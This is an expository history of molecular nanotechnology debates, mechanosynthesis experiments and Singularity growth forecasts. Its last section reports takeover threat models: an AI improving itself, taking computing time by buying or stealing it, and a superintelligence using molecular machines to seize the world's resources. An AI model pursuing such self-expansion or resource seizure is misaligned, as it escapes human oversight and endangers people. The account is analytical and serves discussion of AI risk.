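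Asked about funding in the comments, Jones said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology but would give its authors $2 million for preliminary studies. Freitas and Merkle called his objections "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" and said that nobody had yet done any intense research on diamond machinery. Jones replied in Soft Machines' *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* that this was a matter of opinion "until the show has actually started". The lack of research helps Drexler's side against the claim that assemblers are impossible, since nobody had tried and failed, but it also weakens any forecast that gives a date, because nobody knew how long the problems would take to solve.

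### From assemblers to nanofactories

In his exchange with Smalley, Drexler defended the factory described in *Nanosystems*, not the roaming assembler he had described in 1986. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler argued that productive nanomachinery does not need to move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. A builder of gray goo would have to add all these abilities deliberately, which would be very difficult and bring little benefit.

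The change makes an accident much less likely, because the machinery stops working when someone cuts off its electricity or its special chemicals. The factories could still multiply, but people or robots would have to install each new one. If a nanofactory took just under three hours to make another and workers took a day to connect it, the doubling time would be about 27 hours. A government could count the factories and restrict their supplies. Phoenix and Drexler worried more about countries deliberately using nanofactories to make weapons than about accidents.

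The factory design also weakens Smalley's objection, because an arm on a production line can repeat a single reaction under conditions chosen for it, while a general-purpose arm would need to perform many. The line as a whole still needs enough reactions to make all its own parts.

Another difficulty is getting from the first tiny device to a factory. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, by Phoenix, starts from a hypothetical nanoscale fabricator and works out how many fabricators could be combined into a tabletop machine that could make duplicates and larger versions of itself. Phoenix could estimate the minimum time for fabrication but not for the whole process, because engineers would need to debug and redesign each larger version. Calculations of doubling time assume this work is already complete.

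### Reviews from 2004 to 2015

Official reviewers did not resolve the dispute. In a 2004 report, the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the report covered the subject only briefly and mostly discussed assemblers, so its criticism may not apply to nanofactories.

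The US National Research Council examined the question more closely in 2006, at Congress's request. Its committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it found his ideas hard to evaluate because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It concluded that the attainable range of reactions, error rates, speeds and energy efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding for experiments.

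This conclusion matters for the argument about runaway growth because a factory's doubling time depends on those quantities, above all on how fast its arms work. If each arm managed 100 operations a second instead of a million and nothing else changed, the 10,000-second doubling time in *Nanosystems* would become just over three years. The machines would still multiply exponentially, but many ordinary industries have grown faster for short periods. Someone can therefore accept that nanofactories are possible and still doubt that they would cause runaway growth.

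In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, which manages several US national laboratories, produced a roadmap for "productive nanosystems", meaning molecular systems that make other molecular structures under programmed control. They published it in January 2008. It covered two routes, one using microscope probes and the other using DNA, proteins and similar molecules that assemble themselves. Jones joined the working group despite his doubts because he thought the project was a step towards normal scientific debate.

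For its 2015 review, Open Philanthropy spoke to Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and Adam Marblestone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of them thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, though Moriarty expected it to work for only a limited range of materials. Open Philanthropy found no generally accepted proof or refutation. Drexler and Phoenix suggested that a powerful version might be developed in less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The others expected it to take longer.

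That decade has passed without a nanofactory, but this does not refute Drexler and Phoenix, because neither of their conditions was met. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) described the field as still at an early stage and mostly confined to specialised applications, with a literature dominated by older and more speculative papers.

### Building with carbon at 4 kelvin

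A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a fine needle so close to a surface that electrons jump the gap, and it maps the atoms by measuring this current. In 1990 researchers at IBM reported using one to drag xenon atoms across nickel into patterns. Xenon sticks only weakly to metal, so this showed that atoms could be positioned precisely, but not that strong chemical bonds could be formed. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used the pressure of a similar probe to lift single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. A persistent problem was that experimenters seldom knew how the atoms at the end of the needle were arranged.

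Advocates meanwhile worked on designs for better tips. Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface* reports that a team including Freitas and Merkle used more than 100,000 hours of processor time to simulate a tip containing germanium in 2006. The simulated tip placed a pair of carbon atoms on diamond at both room temperature and 80 kelvin, but nobody could make the tip at the time.

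Freitas and Merkle now work with CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The firm began as Nanofactory Corporation, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a biographical note on one of the firm's scientists. Its researchers solved the problem of not knowing the structure of the microscope's needle by reversing the roles of the probe and the surface. They build on the flat end of a silicon probe and scatter upright molecules over the surface opposite. Each molecule has three legs that grip the surface and a rigid cage topped by germanium, two carbon atoms and an iodine cap. Because the chemists know the molecule's structure, they can use it both to image the building site and as a tool.

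Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, first used such a molecule to remove hydrogen. They raised the voltage to knock off the iodine, which exposed a reactive carbon atom, and lined it up with a chosen hydrogen atom on the silicon. They then set the voltage to zero, brought the two sides together, pulled them apart and took another image, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time until the hydrogen moved to the carbon. An energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the reaction at a distance, but they calculated that it disappears when the two sides are close enough. The method removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. Because there was no voltage or current, mechanical movement alone must have driven the reaction.

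Adding atoms took more preparation. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, worked at 4 kelvin, or about minus 269 degrees Celsius. They removed two hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-covered silicon, which exposed two reactive silicon atoms. A tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms pressed the pair against this spot and withdrew, leaving the carbon as a bridge between the two silicon atoms. Using a new tool for each pair, the team placed nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also joined a second pair to one already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported on silicon before.

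| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one of the pairs to four carbon atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four without a mistake is about 70 per cent. The product is two short chains with eight carbon atoms in total.

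These results disprove the strongest form of the sticky fingers objection. The team calculated that the carbon pair bonds about 1 per cent more strongly to the germanium tool than to silicon, which suggests that the pair should often have stayed on the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The fat fingers problem did not prevent the reactions either, although in nine of 351 attempts the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site instead of delivering its carbon.

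Smalley's later argument, about getting the wrong reaction, has more support. Cowie and colleagues note that when the same laboratory pressed carbon pairs onto bare silicon, it got a wide variety of structures. The researchers achieved success rates above 90 per cent only when they covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed the right two atoms. Drexler had proposed changing the conditions as a remedy in 2003, and here it worked. But each new product may need its own tool and its own preparation. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), another team at the company used a different molecule to pull silicon atoms out of a surface. Smalley's list is still very short. Somewhereville counts four kinds of operation so far: removing hydrogen, carbon or silicon, and adding a carbon pair.

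The published account of the carbon work does not give a building speed, but the process must be slow, because the microscope takes a new image after every small step towards the surface and has to find an unused molecule for each pair. Automation may help. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have built an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules with atomic precision. Such software could run a microscope day and night, but it would not make the probe move at the speeds in *Nanosystems*.

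### Machines made of DNA and protein

The other route in the 2007 roadmap follows Drexler's original plan of 1981, which begins with biological molecules. In DNA origami, invented in 2006, hundreds of short strands fold one long strand into a planned shape. Trillions of copies form at once in a test tube, so the method is far more productive than building with a microscope. It is also much less precise, because a designer can attach things to a flat origami sheet only at points about 6 nanometres apart, or some forty carbon–carbon bond lengths.

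Some of these structures move. In 2018 a group at the Technical University of Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long on a square platform and used electric fields to swing it to chosen positions within milliseconds. MNT Weekly Delta (2026), a digest of research in the field, lists work published in November 2025 on arrays of DNA robots that can change shape. A later issue reports new rules for folding origami faster and with fewer failures, as well as software for designing structures thousands of nanometres across. These advances make DNA a better scaffold, but although the arm can carry a particle or another strand of DNA, it is too flexible to control which of two neighbouring atoms will react.

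Small synthetic molecules can already do a little programmed chemistry. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a ring that travels along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids and joins them in the order it meets them. It took hours to form each bond, whereas a ribosome forms about 20 a second. Removing the amino acids also erases the sequence stored on the track, so each machine can make only one molecule of the product.

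Protein design has advanced more dramatically. AI has made it far easier to design new proteins and to predict how natural ones fold. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for structure prediction. In 2022 Baker's laboratory designed protein axles and rings that fit together as rotors, although these had no power source and turned only with the random motion of the surrounding water. In 2025 the laboratory reported that it had designed enzymes that carry out a multi-step reaction, with crystal structures that matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres.

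This supports the first part of Drexler's plan, but the step from soft protein machines to stiff ones remains uncertain. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he did not see how anyone would take that step, though he could not rule it out. Drexler proposes an intermediate stage, a kind of molecular 3D printer that would work in liquid and place building blocks to within about a nanometre, but no one has built one. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal, even as designed proteins, DNA structures and automated laboratories become practical.

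### The distance to a machine that copies itself

The table compares the carbon experiments with some of the targets in *Nanosystems*, as Open Philanthropy lists them.

| | CBN Nano Technologies, 2026 | *Nanosystems*, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4 kelvin | about 300 kelvin |
| Speed | Several images for each operation | More than a million operations a second for each device |
| Largest product | 18 carbon atoms | One kilogram in less than 10,000 seconds |
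| Copying | None | Production equipment doubles in less than 10,000 seconds |

*Nanomedicine, Volume I*, by Freitas, puts a minimal mechanical computer for an assembler at about 70 million atoms. A microscope placing two atoms a minute, which is probably optimistic, would take 67 years to build the computer alone. Without repairs, it could make no more than about one mistake in 35 million operations and still have a reasonable chance of success, whereas the carbon experiments had one in 15. Automatic detection and repair would relax this requirement, but the team has not shown that it can remove a misplaced carbon pair and try again.

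A million probes working side by side could cut the 67 years to 35 minutes, but mechanosynthesis would not make the probes. Conventional industry makes the microscope, its refrigerator and its vacuum chamber, and chemists make the tool molecules in flasks. Faster placement would therefore raise output without starting the feedback loop in productive capacity.

The closest thing to exponential copying in artificial nanotechnology uses DNA. In 2017 researchers at New York University reported small DNA rafts that act as templates for new ones. Each cycle of heating, cooling and ultraviolet light roughly doubled the number of copies, and 24 cycles produced more than seven million. But the researchers had to supply ready-made DNA tiles, which the rafts only arranged in pairs. The replicator in Drexler's bottle would have built its own arms and computer from simple molecules.

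## 2006 to 2010: the Singularity as a jump in economic growth

In 2009 the Foresight Institute published an argument that a nanofactory could transform the world economy by copying itself once every year and a half, rather than in the hours Drexler had calculated. In this argument, the Singularity meant a large rise in the growth rate of world output, whether the extra work came from people, software or machines. The historical figures came from Robin Hanson, who thought that cheap manufacturing by itself would hardly change growth.

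### Growth at the pace of computing

The argument appears in several posts on the Foresight Institute's blog, chiefly *Singularity, part 2* and the later *What Foresight is about*. The author was almost certainly J. Storrs Hall, whose *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as the institute's president in 2009 and 2010. The series began soon after the founding of Singularity University, which *Singularity, part 1* calls recent. *What Foresight is about* refers to a widely shared piece on climate, apparently the one that News 9's *Hockey stick observed in NOAA ice core data* (2009) credited to Hall on 10 December.

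Hall argued that intelligence matters because it gets more done. A person with pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers that an unaided person cannot, so in a sense people have been making greater-than-human intelligence for centuries, and the result has been economic growth. He expected computing's growth rates to spread to most physical and intellectual work. After a transition lasting roughly a decade in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s, world output would grow by 70 to 100 per cent a year instead of about 5 per cent. Even at 70 per cent, output would double in just under 16 months, compared with about 14 years at 5 per cent.

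He disliked the word "singularity" because he thought positive feedback produces exponential growth, not infinities. In the growth equation above, that is true only when φ is exactly 1. But his forecast requires only a much shorter doubling time, not growth faster than exponential.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hall took his historical evidence from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). The paper divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at roughly fixed intervals, separated by much shorter transitions. The economic historian Brad DeLong had estimated world output back to one million BC, mostly from population figures. Hanson replaced the oldest of these estimates and fitted exponential curves to 54 data points covering two million years. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode.

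| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

World output has recently doubled about every 15 years. In Hanson's fit, the change from farming to industry is gradual and was still going on in 2000, so the curve approaches its 6.3-year doubling time only later. With a 15-year doubling time instead, the industrial economy grows about 60 times as fast as the farming economy.

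In 2008, Hanson used the factors of 60 and 250 in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for a general audience in IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that if another jump of similar size occurred, the economy would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by these factors gives a range of three weeks to three months. The 6.3-year figure implies nine to 38 days, which is closer to his range.

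He also used the number of doublings in each era to guess when a jump might come. The hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven times, while industry had doubled ten times by 2008. If the industrial era lasts for a similar number of doublings to those two, the next transition was already overdue. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the transition would come by about 2075.

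The early data cannot support strong conclusions, because the output figures until the last few centuries are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence. Hanson tested his method by refitting the curves using only data up to 1900. A sum of four exponentials predicted that output would rise 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it rose 37-fold. His preferred version, which produced the table above, predicted only a 22-fold rise. The test shows that such curves can predict growth within a mode that has already begun. A harder test would be to predict industrial growth from data ending in 1700, before it had shown up in the figures.

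Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but notes that this could reflect continuous acceleration instead of a new mode. Hanson found that a single accelerating curve fitted his data much worse than a series of growth modes, with an average error of 10 per cent against 1.7 per cent, and that the curve reached infinity in 2004. This result does not rule out other forms of continuous acceleration.

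### The information advance and the physical one

Hall found a doubling time of weeks "a bit hard to swallow" and looked for a mechanism behind the jumps. Farming let people live in towns, which led to food stores and more trade. Industry used machines to make machines. He thought each transition resembled a "ka-boom", in which an advance in handling information (the "ka") came before its physical consequences (the "boom"). Printing and science came before the Industrial Revolution, while writing and older marks such as tallies came before farming. Computers and the internet would be the "ka" of the next transition.

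He then noticed that the number of scientific papers had doubled every 15 years from the 1700s, long before the economy did. If advances in information determine how fast the physical economy later grows, the economy should come to double about every year, as computing does. He also got this figure from the sizes of the earlier jumps. The first multiplied the growth rate by 250 and the second by 60, about a quarter as much, so the third might multiply it by 15, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one.

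Hall wanted the jumps to shrink because jumps of constant size would make the economy infinite in a finite time. If every era contained ten doublings and the economy doubled 60 times as fast in each era as in the one before, an endless series of future eras would fit into a few years. This is a reasonable objection to extending Hanson's pattern forever, but it does not show how large the next jump should be.

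The farming case adds almost no support to Hall's argument. Hall admitted that nobody can measure how fast early writing spread, so there is no growth rate to compare with that of farming. The order of events is also doubtful. People in the Middle East had farmed for about 6,000 years before anyone there wrote, while the oldest cave paintings predate farming by tens of thousands of years. An advance that came so long before or after farming does not explain much about it.

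That leaves the Industrial Revolution, where the match depends on what one counts. Hanson reports that scientific journals doubled every 15 years, important discoveries every 20 and the number of American engineers every 10. Between 1650 and 1750, journals and scientific societies had doubled only about every 30 years. Someone forecasting industrial growth in 1750 could have defended any figure in this range. Hanson thought the coincidence was only weak evidence that science was the source of industrial growth.

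The pattern of shrinking jumps is no better supported, because two jumps give only one ratio. In Hanson's preferred fit, the same two jumps are about 250-fold and 140-fold. If that decline continued, the next jump would be about 84-fold, cutting the doubling time from 6.3 years to roughly four weeks. Adding the jump from brain growth to hunting makes the sequence 150, 250 and 140, which is not a steady decline. The same history would therefore support several forecasts, including Hall's one-year doubling time.

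### The arithmetic of an 18-month nanofactory

Hall had a better argument that did not depend on prehistory. *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision* uses the word "autogeny" for technology that helps to make more of itself. Hall wrote that a satellite navigation unit can plan a route about as well as a person but does not help build the next AI device. A factory robot that can make factory robots, however, can take people out of the production loop. Hall listed biotechnology, software, robotics and desktop fabricators as other technologies that might support such a loop, and expected AI to reach that point a decade before nanotechnology.

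The later post applied this to nanofactories and claimed that copying themselves every 18 months would be enough for growth like Moore's law. Doubling in 18 months means growth of 59 per cent a year, somewhat below Hall's range. Growth of 70 per cent would require a nanofactory to copy itself in just under 16 months. Both figures assume that it makes only copies of itself. If it spent half its time making goods for people, each copy would take three years and capacity would grow by 26 per cent a year.

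Hall also imagined that nanofactories arrive in 2050 and allow ten billion times as much machinery as in 2009. That increase takes just over 33 doublings, or about 50 years at 18 months each, so the world would reach that level around 2100 rather than when the first nanofactory arrived. A small difference in the growth rate has a large effect over 50 years. At 70 per cent a year, machinery would grow about 330 billion-fold.

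Energy would limit this growth well before then. The world used energy at a rate of about 16 terawatts in 2009. If energy use rose in step with machinery, it would take 13 or 14 doublings, or about 20 years, to equal all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Making every machine a thousand times more efficient would delay this by only another 15 years. Hall wrote that there would not be enough fuel, air or cooling for so many machines, most of which would probably have to be in space. His example of everyone owning a space shuttle instead of a car falls far short of his figure, since a shuttle orbiter weighed only about 50 times as much as a car.

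The constraints do not rule out a decade or two of very fast growth in machinery. Whether total output would grow as fast depends on how much of the economy consists of making things.

### What people would still have to pay for

In a mailing-list post, *Social Implications of Nanotech*, Hanson (2003) wrote that manufacturing accounts for about 15 per cent of the cost of most consumer goods. Only about a third of that pays for physical capital such as machines and buildings, and the rest goes on labour and design. A product that sells for $100 therefore includes about $5 for the factory and its equipment. In another post, Hanson estimated that if manufacturing and design both became free, people would still pay for more than 70 per cent of what they already paid for.

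| What becomes free | Saving on each $100 | Gain in what people can buy | Equivalent in ordinary growth at 3 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and their equipment | $5 | 5% | Under 2 years |
| All manufacturing | $15 | 18% | 5.5 years |
| Manufacturing and design | Less than $30 | Less than 43% | At most 12 years |

Each gain happens once and does not make later growth any faster, a distinction Hanson had already drawn in his 1998 reply to Vinge.

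The table probably understates what a nanofactory could do. People would buy more of whatever became cheap, and new products might be worth far more to them than lower prices on old ones. Nanofactories would also make equipment for farms, hospitals and power stations, so savings would reach well beyond manufacturing. But they would not make land, medical care or teaching free. As manufactured goods got cheaper, people would spend a growing share of their money on things nanofactories could not supply.

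Hanson doubted that nanotechnology would lead the jump mainly because of the cost of labour. In the IEEE Spectrum article he noted that about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. He expected the next growth mode to come from machines that could do most human work, because human time and attention are scarce in every part of the economy. He thought radical nanotechnology would only reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing.

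Labour makes a large difference to Hall's forecast. Growth models often assume that when capital is multiplied by some factor, with labour and technology unchanged, output is multiplied by about the cube root of that factor. Ten billion times as much machinery would then raise output about 2,150-fold. Over 50 years, output would grow by 17 per cent a year, which is extraordinary by historical standards but far below the 59 per cent growth in machinery. Much of the machinery would stand idle because there would be too few people to use it. If machines could also replace the people, output could grow as fast as the machinery.

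### Hanson's five scenarios for nanotechnology

In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, which grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in December 2003, Hanson added assumptions about nanotechnology one at a time to find which ones produce large economic effects.

| Scenario | New assumption | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | New products, such as cheaper sensors and small medical implants |
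| General plants | General-purpose factories replace most specialised ones | Cheaper retooling and more varied products |
| Local production | Small automated plants in or near homes do most manufacturing | Little spending on transport or factory labour |
| Over-capacity | Local plants are so cheap that they usually stand idle | Design, marketing and regulation make up most of the cost of goods |
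| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | A possibly large and sudden advantage for whoever has it first |

The second step is less certain than enthusiasts tend to assume. Hanson compared general-purpose factories with general-purpose computers, which replaced most specialised signal processors even though those were faster and used less energy. Computers replaced them because mass production made computers cheap and programming them was easier than designing a new device for each task. A general factory would need similar advantages to outweigh its extra time, energy and waste.

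Over-capacity explains how goods could cost little more than energy and raw materials. Ordinary factories save little money by running below capacity, but they normally run close to it, so customers have to pay for the equipment. A home computer sits idle most of the time, so one more hour of use costs almost nothing. A nanofactory that is busy copying itself has no idle time, so an hour spent making a chair delays the next factory. Until people have more factories than they need, the price of the chair would reflect that delay.

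Self-reproduction is only one possible route to over-capacity. Hanson pointed out that self-copying factories might cost much more to design than ordinary desktop factories. If the ordinary ones were already cheap and common, the first self-copying factory would bring little further change. It would have a large advantage only if it appeared while manufacturing was still expensive, copied itself quickly, and came with many ready-to-use designs. Hall's 18-month nanofactory would be too slow to count as Hanson's fifth scenario.

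Hanson again considered whether the change would be sudden in *My Critique Of Drexler*, written 27 years after *Engines of Creation*. He accepted most of Drexler's claims about what mature nanotechnology could do, including much faster production and retooling. But he guessed that industry had already come 10 to 30 per cent of the way without any visible acceleration, and that the rest would take one to three centuries. If society approached nanofactories in many small steps, the savings in the table would arrive gradually and might never cause a jump in growth.

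### Capital and invention growing together

The argument that free manufacturing brings a one-time gain treats invention as separate from production. If better equipment also speeds up research, growth can keep accelerating. In the capital and research model from Sandberg's review, described briefly above, production and invention can run away together even when neither would alone. With a fixed population, the model reduces to two equations:

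K′ = cK^α A^(1−α)

A′ = bK^β A^θ

K is the stock of capital, A is the level of technology, and b and c are positive constants. The first equation assumes that people invest a fixed share of output in new capital, and that capital never wears out. The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on capital. In the second equation, β measures how much extra equipment helps a fixed number of researchers, and θ measures how much existing technology helps them develop more technology.

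The threshold is β + θ = 1. If capital and technology both double, K′ also doubles because the exponents in the first equation add up to 1, so capital keeps the same proportional growth rate. In the second equation, A′ rises by a factor of 2^(β+θ). This is more than double if β + θ is greater than 1, so technology's proportional growth rate increases, and less than double if the sum is below 1, so that rate falls.

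In this example, α = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, and capital and technology both start at 1 and grow by 5 per cent a year. The sum β + θ is 0.8 when β = 0.2 and 1.2 when β = 0.6. The table also shows technology growing while capital stays fixed.

| Technology reaches | Capital fixed | θ + β = 0.8 | θ + β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 years | 15 years | 13 years |
| 4 | 37 years | 32 years | 25 years |
| 16 | 102 years | 71 years | 46 years |
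| 1,024 | 750 years | 256 years | 93 years |
| infinity | never | never | 184 years |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises related models for their "knife edge conditions", because a return slightly below 1 leads to finite growth and one slightly above 1 leads to infinity. This is a fair objection to forecasts of infinite growth, but a small difference in the exponents matters little for decades, as in the single growth equation. Even the two cases in the table, whose exponents are well apart, reach the first doubling only about two years apart. When θ + β is 1.2, technology is growing by only about 12 per cent a year after 93 years, and does not reach 70 per cent a year until about year 165.

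A self-copying nanofactory changes the first equation, because its growth would not depend on people saving part of an output that needs labour. If nanofactories double every 18 months and their design never improves, technology eventually doubles every 18 × (1 − θ)/β months. This is three years when β is 0.2 and one year when β is 0.6. In both cases invention grows very fast but exponentially, because the copying time is fixed. If better technology also keeps shortening the copying time, however slightly, the equations reach infinity in finite time on either side of the old threshold.

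The result then depends on β. With ten times as much equipment, researchers make about 1.6 times as many discoveries if β is 0.2, and four times as many if it is 0.6. If the number of scientists stayed the same, most of the extra instruments would probably go unused, which favours the lower figure. Automated engineering would raise β, because machines would then do some of the researchers' work as well as supply their tools.

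## 2007 to 2025: nanotechnology as something a superintelligence would invent

In Drexler's 1986 loop, assemblers would build the computers that ran advanced AI. Writers who put AI first instead expected it to improve itself on ordinary computers and then invent molecular nanotechnology. In their version, nanotechnology no longer helps cause the Singularity, but it still affects how soon a superintelligence could change the physical world.

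### Three schools and nine meanings

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools. The accelerating change school, where he put Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds itself up along fairly smooth curves. The event horizon school, represented by Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what happens once minds are greater than human. The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that better minds design better minds. Yudkowsky thought the schools' basic claims supported one another but their strong versions conflicted. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, for example, assumes that superhuman minds will be predictable and will not speed up the trend.

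The post mentions nanotechnology once, as something that would help progress run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. Hall's forecast for the Foresight Institute belongs with Kurzweil's under accelerating change, although Hall expected growth to jump to a new steady rate, not to keep speeding up. Drexler's feedback loop fits none of the schools well. It resembles the intelligence explosion, but it runs through factories and design software and does not need a mind that improves itself.

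Sandberg's nine meanings offer a closer match.

| Meaning | What happens | Nearest nanotechnology version |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy with it | Kurzweil's and Hall's |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Drexler's loop |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | None |
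| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones appear | None, though Drexler and Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to help |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what comes next | Sandberg's own glossary of the 1990s |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace old ones | Hall's new growth mode, loosely |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger gains, then a crisis | None |
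| Inflection point | Growth passes from speeding up to slowing down | Drexler's plateau |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | None |

Drexler's version takes up two rows because it describes both a rise and its end. He gave a mechanism for the rise and attributed the slowdown to the limits of natural law, so Yudkowsky's earlier dismissal of the inflection point as a definition with no argument behind it is unfair to him.

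These lists have no row for self-copying factories whose design never improves. Sandberg was interested in the growth of technological and cognitive ability, and such factories would increase only the quantity of goods. People who start from these lists can therefore overlook runaway growth in productive capacity.

### Why an intelligence explosion needs no new factories

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI could reinvest by finding better algorithms, spreading onto more computers or running faster.

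He illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and their number doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, as fragments of split atoms decayed. Without those late neutrons, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second.

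The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much improvement it produces. If each round adds 10 per cent to an AI's ability, that ability doubles in a little over seven rounds. Doubling takes about a week if each round is a day of rewriting software, but about 22 years if each round requires building a chip plant over three years.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to choose the short cycles. It could rewrite its own code and buy or steal time on existing computers, and would build new chip plants only when quicker improvements had run out. At seventeen he had asked what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research, the idea behind the speed explosion described earlier. By 2013 he no longer thought Moore's law would matter much, because he expected most of the gains to come from algorithms.

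Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes, depending on the size of the returns. In an "intelligence fizzle", each extra unit of performance takes exponentially more work. For example, if the return is the natural logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work return 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed to Hanson, AI systems gradually take over more of the world's work, and growth speeds up as they do. In an intelligence explosion, one system improves itself far faster than the surrounding economy grows.

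Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns was human evolution. The brains of human ancestors grew only about fourfold in five million years, and later advances did not take ten times as long as earlier ones. A sceptic can answer that people outdo chimpanzees largely because they can share knowledge through language, a threshold a species crosses only once. Yudkowsky accepted that such thresholds exist but doubted that humans had already passed all the important ones. The evidence is indirect either way, since it concerns how hard it was for brains to improve through natural selection, not how hard it would be for engineers to improve software. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

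The argument for doing without factories is weaker if the first very capable AI already needs a large share of the world's computers, because it has little room to expand. Yudkowsky could not rule this out, and it is closer to how AI developed in the following decade, when companies trained their best systems on enormous numbers of chips. He replied that an AI with so much hardware and poor algorithms would gain even more from better ones. Those gains could keep the loop going for a while, but nobody knows how long.

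### From thought to physical power

In the 2013 paper, the AI develops nanotechnology after it has used up the improvements available on existing hardware. By then it can predict how proteins fold, so it designs proteins that serve as better molecular machinery and uses them to make faster processors. Drexler proposed this route in 1981, but here an AI designs the proteins. Nanotechnology is still part of a feedback loop, but it now restarts the AI's growth after the AI has already improved a great deal without it.

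Nick Bostrom's view changed in a similar direction. In 1998 he had left open whether nanotechnology or superintelligence would come first. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* concentrates on the growth of intelligence, which he describes with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the speed of an AI takeoff depends on the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the well-directed effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Assemblers could affect this ratio by supplying better computers, but a takeoff does not require them. The book treats nanotechnology mainly as something that a superintelligence highly skilled at research could develop and then use to act on the world without a large human workforce. Bostrom also argued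 that it would be better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help people manage the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on nanotechnology even less in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main scenario deliberately leaves out general atomically precise manufacturing, which they discuss in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of an online supplement. They worry that a superintelligence with molecular machines could quickly build its own infrastructure and take control of the world's resources. They call this a best guess and write that people would lose to a superintelligence even without molecular machines. An argument against nanotechnology therefore cannot refute the book, but it can rule out the fastest way they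 describe for a superintelligence to gain physical power.

### Biology as evidence that molecular factories are possible

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are already solar-powered factories, about a micrometre wide, that copy themselves in less than a day. Living things can also make hard materials that contain little protein, such as bone, by first making proteins that gather and arrange the ingredients.

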